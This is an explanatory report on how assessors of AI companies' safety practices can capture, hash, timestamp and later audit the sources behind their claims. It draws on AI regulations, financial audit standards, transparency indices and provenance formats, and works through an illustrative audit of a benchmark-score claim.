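The EU's AI Act goes into the most detail. It sets rules for high-risk systems, which are those used where mistakes can seriously harm people, such as software that screens job applicants. Once these rules apply, Article 11 will require the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include test logs and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

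If this documentation cites a research paper as evidence that a safeguard works, Article 18 requires the provider to keep the sentence and its citation for ten years, but not the paper itself. A regulator who checks the claim in year eight may have to rely on a copy kept by someone else.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how they trained and tested the model and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under Measure 7.4 of the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory's report on a model should include any available reports from outside evaluators, and can do so with a valid hyperlink. The linked report could later change or disappear, a risk the signatory could avoid by attaching the file.

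If a developer materially changes the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which helps an auditor see when and why a policy changed. The developer must also keep any information it redacts for five years, so a regulator can later ask to see it. Neither rule covers outside studies that the framework cites.

The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act would have required more, including that developers record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so an assessor should check the final text before relying on this requirement or on the retention period in the table.

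These laws bind developers, but universities and non-profits produce most of the scorecards and comparisons in this field. None of the laws requires a researcher who grades a company's safety policy to keep a copy of it.

### What financial auditors have to keep

ISA 230 (paragraph 8) and AS 1215 (paragraph .06) set the same basic test for an audit file. It must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the original auditor did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded.

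A list of titles, URLs and retrieval dates would fail a test like this, because it contains none of the evidence.

ISA 230 allows an auditor to include extracts or copies of a client's records but does not require it. Under paragraph .10 of AS 1215, the file should contain extracts or copies of any significant contracts the auditor inspected, but for other documents it is enough to identify the items. An AI assessor who adopted the AS 1215 rule would keep copies of the sources behind the central claims and precise references for the rest.

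That would be too little for most AI assessments. A financial auditor's client normally has to keep its own invoices and ledgers, so a reference number leads to a document that should still exist, but a company does not have to keep last year's blog post online. An extract is also weaker than a copy, because the person whose work is under review chooses what to quote.

AS 1215 also forbids auditors from deleting anything from the file after the date on which it is complete. They can add material, but must record the date, the name of the person who added it and the reason. AI assessors could adopt this rule unchanged. An assessor who corrects a claim after publication could keep the old capture, add the new one and record the same details.

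### OSCAL and PROV

Two existing formats can carry some of the information that the laws leave out. Neither was designed for AI safety assessments.

OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language) is NIST's format for writing security plans and assessment results as structured data. An OSCAL document can end with a list of resources, such as policies and reports. Each resource can have one or more links, and each link can contain the file's address, its type, and a digest with the name of the hash function. If an assessor listed the September 2024 edition of the o1 system card with its SHA-256 digest, a program could download the file years later and check whether it was the same file.

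The digest is optional, so a valid OSCAL document may contain links without digests. A resource can also include the file itself, encoded as Base64 text, to guard against losing it. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so a 5 MB PDF takes up about 6.7 MB. That is reasonable for a few important sources, but a hundred such PDFs would take up about 670 MB, and it would be easier to store them separately and list their digests.

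PROV is a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, published in 2013, for describing where something came from. It has three basic terms: an entity is a thing, an activity is something that happened, and an agent is whoever was responsible. An assessor could describe a saved system card like this:

- The PDF is an entity.
- A download at 14:05 UTC on November 20, 2024 is the activity that generated it.
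- The assessor is the agent who carried out the download.
- A table in the assessment is a second entity, derived from the PDF.

PROV also has terms for a revision, a quotation and a primary source. An assessor could use them to record that the December 2024 card is a revision of the September one, or that Anthropic's hub summarises a system card and is not the original. These records are useful when a claim has passed through several documents.

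A PROV description is only a statement by the person who wrote it, and PROV has no standard field for a digest, though users can add their own. OSCAL and PROV work well together because OSCAL can be used to identify the exact file and PROV to record its history.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many uses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Seven of the companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents.

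Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of those six, shows what the index records for each indicator: the score, the reason for it, a passage from a source or a comment from the company, and usually a reference. This is much better than a footnote that gives only a title, because a reader can compare the passage with the judgement.

Anthropic wrote in its Claude 4 system card that it used several methods to clean its training data, "including deduplication and classification". The researchers gave no point for this indicator, partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. If Anthropic deleted that word, the score would look harsh to anyone who read only the live document, but the researchers' quotation would still show the wording they scored.

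A reader can also see where the researchers interpreted the text. In explaining another score, they wrote that Anthropic acquires data by "licensing". The quoted passage mentions non-public data from third parties, but not licences. The interpretation is probably right, and readers can check it against the passage.

The record of the sources themselves is weaker. The entries for the first 49 indicators contain no retrieval dates, digests or links to archived copies. Some references are only labels in the text, such as "System card". One is a Google Docs document, which its owner can edit without changing the address.

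In the entry on web crawling, Stanford CRFM gives two different addresses for PDFs of the Claude 4 system card and does not explain whether these are two editions or two copies of one file. An auditor may be able to tell from the file names, each of which has 40 hexadecimal digits, the length of a SHA-1 digest. If the host names each file after its digest, the auditor can confirm this by hashing the downloads, and the different names would then prove that the files differ. Each address would also identify the version of the file, so no one would need to record a version number separately.

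Some evidence has no public source. The index gave Anthropic a point for disclosing that its models do not derive from other developers' models. The entry contains the statement but gives its source as "Not disclosed", so an auditor who wants to check what Anthropic disclosed has only the index's own report.

In 2024 AI21 Labs told the Foundation Model Transparency Index how much computation and energy it had used to train its model and how much carbon this had emitted. In 2025 it did not disclose these figures. Wan and colleagues had kept the 2024 disclosure, so they could compare the two years and reprint the old figures in a footnote: 6.00 × 10²³ operations, 570,000 to 760,000 kWh, and 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The index's public repository lists the 2024 company reports among its contents, along with the scores and indicators, under a licence that allows reuse. The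 list does not mention copies of the documents that the reports cite.

A company's submission to the index is safer evidence than a page on its website, because the index publishes the submission and the company cannot quietly revise it. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). More of the index now relies on pages that someone else controls, which makes saved copies more important.

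Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator for every company, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The researchers also sent each company its draft scores, and companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each. The agreement between scorers shows that they read the evidence in much the same way, but not that the evidence was complete, since both worked from the information already gathered. The companies' replies are a better test of completeness, and the average score rose by 9.71 points after them.

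For the six companies that submitted nothing, the team also ran an AI agent on the same search. The agent found relevant information that the humans had missed for 8 to 17 indicators per company, and missed information that the humans had found for 4 to 16. It also returned passages that only seemed relevant, so a person had to check its results. Neither search was complete, so where a score of zero means that no information was found, the information may still exist.

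The timetable makes the missing retrieval dates a bigger problem. The team prepared its reports in May and June 2025, companies responded in August and September, and the results came out in December. An auditor can't tell whether an undated entry describes a page as it stood in May or in September.

### The White House commitments and evidence of absence

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split eight commitments into 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. Two authors separately scored each company on every indicator and had to supply a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

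Wang and colleagues used only information that companies had published themselves, and set a cutoff of December 31, 2024, so a document published in 2025 cannot count against a score. They released every final score with a justification and references, along with their search scripts and the sources they had compiled. That compilation will be most valuable for a later audit if it contains the documents and not just their addresses, because they found that companies "often deprecate documents on their websites".

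An assessor can document a score of one by saving the page that supports it. A score of zero is harder to document because it means that the search found no sufficient public evidence, so there may be no page to save. Eleven companies received zero for the whole commitment on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

An assessor can save a record of the search. Wang and colleagues searched by hand and also sent a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search service, for each company and indicator. They published the wording of the question. An auditor can run it again but will get today's results, which may include documents that were not online in 2024. To show that a score of zero was fair at the time, the assessor would also need to keep the list of results and copies of the pages the assessor rejected.

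Wang and colleagues report an average score of 53% in one version of the study's abstract and 54% in the conference version. The average in the body of the first version is 53.3%, but the 16 company scores printed beneath it correspond to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%.

There is a larger discrepancy in the scores for protecting model weights. The average is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Eleven companies scored zero, and the highest score, which three companies share, was 66.7%. Even if the remaining two had scored that much as well, the average would be

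5 × 66.7 / 16 = 20.8%

so 22.9% can't be right if the individual scores are. The 17% fits if each of the remaining two met one of the three indicators. None of this affects the main finding, that companies disclose little about how they protect their weights. But an auditor checking a claim that quoted either average would need the released scores to sort it out.

### Other published assessments

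The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies on expert judgement. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They drew mainly on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five completed.

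The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. To check this conclusion, an auditor needs the old and new wording for each company, eight documents in all.

Expert panels also need saved copies. If seven reviewers open the same live page on different days, they may unknowingly grade different texts, and some of their disagreement would then come from changes to the page. Giving every reviewer the same saved copies would prevent this. Survey answers need keeping because an answer sent privately to the institute has no public address, so an auditor depends on the institute to publish or keep it.

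The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are to manage the risks of advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information, with a cutoff of August 31, 2026. It finds that fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Stating the cutoff clearly is good practice, because if a government set up a reporting scheme in September, the finding would look wrong to a reader who missed the date.

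The report's first footnote cites a Stanford report on AI and gives its publisher, title, URL and date of access. This citation is conventional and complete, but it has the weakness described earlier for all such records. A chart in the same chapter combines scores from several organisations, which a note describes as "compiled for this report". To check such a chart, an auditor would need both the compiled table and the original sources, since either could contain an error.

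METR deals well with evidence that it can't publish. In its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) tries to mark each place where a conclusion depends on non-public evidence. It also lists material that Anthropic shared, including an unredacted copy of the report, a draft internal review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and sample data from tests for the Claude 4 system card. Outsiders can't read these documents, but they know that the documents exist, who holds them and which conclusions depend on them. METR could also publish a salted commitment for each document.

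Automated assessments could record their evidence more easily than manual ones, since a program can save whatever it reads. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a system that scores the documentation of AI models. For each of 23 topics, the system searches the web and passes the retrieved text, with source citations, to three language models. Each classifies the topic as covered in detail, only mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority classification. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

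Three votes offer less protection than they seem to, because all three models judge the same retrieved text. If the search misses a system card, or returns a login page in its place, the models will probably agree that the information is absent. An auditor could detect this only by looking at the text the models received. There is little reason not to store that text, since at these prices storage would cost almost nothing compared with the work of reconstructing a search that nobody can repeat.

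Mamirov and colleagues also found that the evidence is scattered. The model cards they examined, which are short descriptions published with AI models, used 947 different section titles, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. They add that developers rarely update documentation when a model changes, and that version numbers are inconsistent or missing. A reference to "the usage section of the model card" may therefore not match any section in the next edition.

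The two transparency studies rate xAI very differently. The company scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 index, tied for last place, while Mamirov and colleagues placed it among the best, with about 80% of the documentation they looked for. Much of the gap probably comes from the criteria. The index covers training data, computation and use of the model, whereas the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. The studies may also have used documents for different models, since the index scored Grok 3. With the source texts from both, an auditor could apply each set of criteria to the same documents and measure how much of the gap remained.

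### A proposal for evidence bundles

A more ambitious idea is to make the evidence part of the decision. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a system that would license an AI system for a particular use in a particular country. The paper describes itself as a blueprint, and the evidence would work as follows:

1. The applicant collects documents such as system cards, test findings and security statements in an evidence bundle, to which people can add but from which they can't remove anything.
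2. The system stores each document under its own digest, with a timestamp.
3. It computes a digest of the whole bundle, called the fingerprint.
4. Before any scoring, it checks that the bundle contains every type of evidence that the rules require. If something is missing, it refuses the application or sends it to a person.
5. It puts the decision, the scores, the version of the rules and the list of evidence into an audit package, and signs a certificate that contains the package's digest.

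Its principle is that "what was known at the time of authorisation must remain permanently knowable". This is close to what a later audit of a safety assessment needs. The documents Saparning lists are mostly about the system under review and come from the people who built or tested it, but the same structure could hold a capture of an outside web page.

The fourth step is the most useful addition to the methods described so far. A manifest shows which files an assessor kept, but the assessor can still publish a claim without a file to support it. If the rules required a capture of every cited source, a program could block the final assessment until all the captures were present.

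Linked digests reliably reveal tampering only if someone outside the system has the original fingerprint or certificate. Saparning therefore goes too far in writing that nobody could alter the evidence without detection and that recomputing the digests removes the need to trust the vendor. A company could also fill a bundle with well-preserved but misleading reports.

The scoring rule also needs work. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, then approves a system only if every score, including risk, is at or above a threshold. Unless the risk scale is reversed, this rule would reject the safest systems. An assessor could adopt the bundle without the rule, since the stored documents and their fingerprint do not depend on the scoring.

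## Checking a cited claim in a later audit

An auditor checking a claim in an assessment starts from its evidence record, which links the claim to a passage in a source, a saved copy of that source, and the details needed to check both the passage and the copy.

### The evidence record

The middle column of the table lists the minimum for any claim. The right-hand column lists what to add for a high-stakes claim, meaning one that would change the assessment's conclusion if it were wrong.

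| Field | Minimum | Add for a high-stakes claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence as published | What the source does not establish |
| Cited passage | The exact words or table cell, with the page, heading or row | Any definitions and qualifications it depends on |
| URL and final URL | The address requested and the address that returned the content | Every redirect in between |
| Publisher's version | The version number, edition or printed date, or "none given" | Other versions the assessor knows of |
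| Capture time | Date, time and time zone | The time of a second capture from another network |
| Fetch outcome | The status code, and whether the saved copy contains the passage | Any failed attempts |
| Files | The PDF or saved page, and where it is | A WARC or WACZ file and a screenshot |
| Digests | SHA-256 of each file | Digests of the text and passage, with the normalisation rules and software version |
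| Archive addresses | Optional | Full addresses of copies in two archives |
| Timestamp | Optional | Tokens from two authorities |
| Person responsible | Who captured the source | Who else checked the passage |

With the minimum record, an auditor can find the passage, check that the file still matches its digest, and judge whether the passage supports the claim. But the auditor must rely on the assessor for the file's date and origin. A single timestamp token for the manifest establishes the date for every claim.

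A program can check the location of a passage if the record is precise enough. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI agents that use tools, stores the quoted words, their digest, and their start and end positions in the document. The checking program compares the quotation with the text at those positions and rejects the record if they differ. Character positions work only with the same extracted text, so a human reader still needs a page or section number.

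An assessor can use Zhang's categories to record the fetch outcome. A source is "dead" if the server returns a 404 or 410 code or the site's name no longer exists, "blocked" if the code is 401, 403 or 429, and "failed" for any other error. If the server returns a success code, the record also needs a label for what arrived, such as "content", "shell" or "challenge". Failed attempts are worth keeping too, because an auditor who sees that a site blocked the assessor twice will understand why the only copy is a hand-saved page. *Assay* (2026), a system for recording claims about software, keeps failed checks and stores results from a checking tool rather than reports from the tool's user.

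Each of Brandes's records of changes to clinical trials lists the claims it supports and those it doesn't. A record might support the claim that a trial's main outcome measure changed after data collection, but not that anyone acted improperly. An assessor could write the same kind of list for a narrow finding, to stop later readers from claiming more than the finding supports.

### The audit in six steps

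1. **Find the copy.** Start with the assessor's file. If it is missing, try the archive addresses, and then any other dated copy or numbered version.
2. **Recompute its digest.** If the result doesn't match, rule out harmless causes such as different normalisation rules. If none explains the mismatch, set this copy aside and look for another.
3. **Check the timestamp.** Check its digest and signature, and whether it dates from soon after the capture.
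4. **Compare an independent copy.** Compare the cited passage, not the whole file.
5. **Read the passage against the claim.** Include the definitions and qualifications around it. If the claim has two parts, judge each separately.
6. **Look at the live source.** This shows whether the claim is still current.

The auditor checks the live source last because starting there may mean judging the assessor against text that did not exist when the assessor wrote the claim.

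Finding a copy of the cited document and checking digests are separate steps, because all the digests can be correct even when that document is missing. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which proposes ways to make the evidence behind AI output visible, reports no mismatched digests among 7,230 stored pieces of text, but warns that this does not show that anyone could restore the evidence after an update or repeat an earlier search. It also reports each check separately. For one record, the authenticity check passed, the content integrity check failed, and the check of whether the evidence supported the claim was "not measured". An auditor who skips a step should likewise say so rather than count it as passed.

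### Verdicts

| Verdict | When an auditor reaches it | What to do with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The copy supports the claim, and so does the live source | Keep it |
| Supported, source changed | The copy supports the claim, but the live source no longer does or has gone | Keep it, add the version or date, and decide whether readers need the newer information |
| Not supported | An intact copy from the right time does not support the claim | Correct or withdraw it |
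| Disputed | Copies from about the same time have different passages, and no ordinary cause explains it | Publish both wordings |
| Unprovable | No surviving copy shows what the source said at the time | Label it, then keep or withdraw it |

Work on software shows most clearly why an "unprovable" verdict is needed. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory for AI coding agents that return to a project after the code it relies on has changed. The memory stores each claim an agent has verified, with a digest of the exact values and logic the agent checked. When a new version of the outside code arrives, the program compares digests and sorts the claims into unaffected, affected and unprovable. A claim is unprovable if something it depends on has changed and the supplier has not delivered the new content.

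Hsu and colleagues treat "unprovable" as a separate state from low confidence, because nothing more the agent can do would settle the claim. In an audit of an assessment, the missing text is usually the old version of the source, which may still turn up in someone's files. Until it does, an auditor who had to choose between "supported" and "not supported" would be guessing.

They also separate a claim's status from the decision about what to do with it. An agent may keep code that works but that it can no longer verify. Likewise, an assessment can keep an unprovable claim about a minor point if it labels the claim as such, but a central claim probably needs new evidence.

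The experiment also tested something close to the weak record of a title, a URL and a date. In each of seven generated software projects, an agent received a new version of the reference code and had to judge which of 96 earlier verifications it could still rely on. Some agents had the stored digests, others had notes saying that someone had checked each item and where, and the rest had no notes. The F1 score is 1 if an agent flags every doubtful item and nothing else.

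| Record available to the agent | Median F1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Median F1, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of the checked content | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Notes of what was checked and where | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| None | 0.286 | 1.000 |

Notes of where someone had checked helped the smaller model, Haiku, no more than having no notes. The larger model often managed without digests because it could recover the old values from the code it was maintaining, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant for that model. A resourceful auditor can sometimes do the same, but only if something else has preserved the old content. The projects were artificial, and each model tried each condition once per project, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

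### Sources missing from the record

The digests in EA-Graph protect a claim only against changes to content that the record lists. If the claim also depends on something unlisted, a change to it triggers no warning, and the claim still appears sound. Hsu and colleagues call this failure especially serious because nobody can distinguish it from correct operation.

Let R be the set of passages on which a claim depends, and A the set in its record. The record is complete only if

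R ⊆ A

A record for the claim that a model meets Anthropic's ASL-2 standard is incomplete if it lists the page that reports this but not the policy that defines ASL-2. If the definition later changed, every digest in the record would still match, so comparing digests would not reveal the change.

Hsu and colleagues suggest building the two sets independently, one from analysing the code and the other from what the agent consulted, and then comparing them. In one of their test sessions, an agent made such a comparison without being asked and found a shared piece of code that no earlier session had listed. For an assessment, the assessor can list the passages they used, and a colleague who has seen only the claim can list what they would need to check it. Anything only on the colleague's list is a possible gap.

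### One claim, audited twice

Suppose an assessor read the ARC-AGI-3 paper in early April 2026, before the ARC Prize Foundation revised it, and wrote, "The best frontier score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37%." The assessor and both records below are invented, but the sources are real.

The weak record contains the paper's title, its address without a version number, and "April 2026". The auditor has no saved copy, digest or timestamp to check, so they open the address and find a best score of 0.50%. They look for other evidence from the same publisher and find ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a post from March 25 that puts the score of frontier AI at 0.26%. The March text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives that score for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 (High), which came second, so the post only seems to confirm that the assessor was wrong.

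An auditor who opens the first version on arXiv will find 0.37%. But the date "April 2026" fits both versions, so the auditor can't choose between "supported, source changed" and "not supported". The auditor therefore records the verdict "unprovable" and notes that the first version contains the figure.

One copy of the paper has the March scores but the date April 20, 2026 on its first page, so an auditor could easily mistake it for the revised version. The typesetting software may have inserted the day it built the file.

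The full record might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The best frontier score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37% |
| Cited passage | Table of semi-private leaderboard scores at release, row for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 0.37% |
| Other passages it depends on | The scoring rule, and the rule that models play without specially written software |
| URL and final URL | The paper's general address, then the PDF of version 1 |
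| Publisher's version | Version 1 |
| Capture time | April 2, 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Fetch outcome | 200, content, passage found |
| Files | The PDF and the response headers |
| Digests | PDF: SHA-256 starting 5e0c71. Passage: SHA-256 starting b9427d, with only spaces and character encoding normalised |
| Archive addresses | Full addresses of copies in two archives, both from April 2 |
| Timestamps | Tokens from two authorities, April 2, 14:20 UTC |
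| Person responsible | The assessor captured the file, and a named colleague checked the passage |

The auditor opens the stored PDF, recomputes its digest and finds that it matches the recorded one. The tokens show that the file existed by April 2. The auditor then downloads version 1 from arXiv as an independent copy and compares the table in the two files. If the server has rebuilt the PDF with a new date on its first page, the digests will differ, but the row for Gemini should be the same.

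Next the auditor reads the passage. The table lists one model each from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Gemini has the highest score. The claim is therefore correct if "frontier score" means the official scores at release. It would not be correct if it meant every AI system, because the table does not cover systems with software written specially for the games.

Finally, the auditor opens the current version of the paper and finds 0.50%. The verdict is "supported, source changed", and the auditor suggests adding "in the first version of the paper" to the claim.

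The assessor would have needed the saved copy even more if they had cited the live results page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In a copy from June 2026, a note on competition entries gives a budget of $50 for 120 tasks. In a copy from September, the note mentions only "competition-specific" limits, so an auditor who had only the live page could not check a claim about the $50 budget. According to both copies, the page also leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, so its top score may not be the best known.

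### What a passed audit leaves open

A claim can pass all six steps even when the source is wrong. The audit of the 0.37% claim shows that the foundation published that score, but not that it ran the tests properly. In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, Bouzinier and Etin (2026) record what a genetics paper asserts in one field and rate how sound the work was in another, with separate ratings for matters such as sample size and replication. They judge a finding's relevance separately, for each question it is applied to. They tried the scheme on six papers, from which they recorded 95 assertions, and describe this as a feasibility test. An evidence record could include a similar rating of soundness, but a matching digest would not be a reason to raise it.

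The audit also depends on someone reading the cited passage properly, because a real source can fail to support the sentence that cites it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten language models that search the web. They downloaded the cited pages and used another language model to score 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of the citations, the answer distorted the source or added something that was not in it. In 27.1%, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for medical advice.

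A model could do well on one problem and badly on the other. Only 8.0% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-5 were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented the source. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. An auditor who checks only whether the words match the source will therefore miss many poor sources. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs.

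These rates may not apply to assessments that people write and check by hand. Some apparent distortions may also come from changed pages or from failed fetches like those Zhang measured. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses, though they removed very short texts before scoring. Their scoring model agreed well with human judges on samples of 200. The study gives good reason to check every citation an AI tool has drafted, even if the link works.

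Contrary evidence that the assessor left out is harder to find, because the audit starts from what the assessor cited. It may be in the same document. The March text of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without special software and 97.1% with software that researchers had written for a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without that software. An assessor who cites the 0.37% to show that current models can't play such games has left out a result that complicates the argument, and an audit that checks only the cited table would miss the omission.

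The sources a text cites may also differ from those that shaped it. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, studied this in a small language model that answers questions from ten retrieved documents and cites up to two. In one example, the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited the right two documents. The researchers then removed each document in turn and regenerated the answer. They classed seven uncited documents as influential and one cited document as having little influence.

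This example is weaker evidence than it sounds. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and mostly counts changed words in the answer. It averaged 0.97 over the ten documents, so even the "weak" cited document must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed most of the wording, but this does not show that the conclusion depended on that document. Faizan and Alharthi also did not run this test on their full set of 7,405 questions.

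The distinction between retrieved and cited documents is still useful. An assessor can keep a list of every source they consulted, with a short reason for each one they did not cite. An auditor can then look for contrary evidence among the rejected sources, although the list won't include sources the assessor never found or chose to leave out.

### Matching the effort to the claim

An assessor with 300 claims may object that nobody has time to fill in eleven fields for each. Storage is cheap, so the real cost is people's time, and most claims do not need the full record. Suppose that a full record takes 20 minutes and a minimal one takes 5. Full records for all 300 claims would take 100 hours. If 30 of the claims are high-stakes, the total is

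30 × 20 + 270 × 5 = 1,950 minutes

or 32.5 hours. A program can reduce this further by filling in the addresses, times, status codes and digests.

The assessor should save a copy of every source, even for minor claims, because they may not be able to get one later, and a claim that seemed minor may become important if a developer disputes it. As long as they have the file, they can add digests of the text or a list of related passages at any time.

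People disagree about which claims are high-stakes. Brandes asked four reviewers to judge 30 changes to clinical trials that a program had rated critical. The reviewers had the same records and instructions, but they confirmed 4, 5, 12 and 17 of the ratings. Reviewers should agree more if they are asked the narrower question of whether the conclusion would still follow without the claim.

*CANONIC* (2026), a paper about a system for governing software projects, shows how to present the result. It ends with an index that lists each "load-bearing" claim with its evidence and, in most cases, a command that a reader can run to check it. The index marks some counts as having grown since the study ended, so a reader has to run the commands for those counts on the version from that time.

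Auditors can divide their time in the same way, by checking all 30 high-stakes claims and a random sample of the rest. If 14 of the other 270 claims are wrong, a sample of 30 has about an 82% chance of including at least one. If the sample contains an error, the auditors should check more of the remaining claims.
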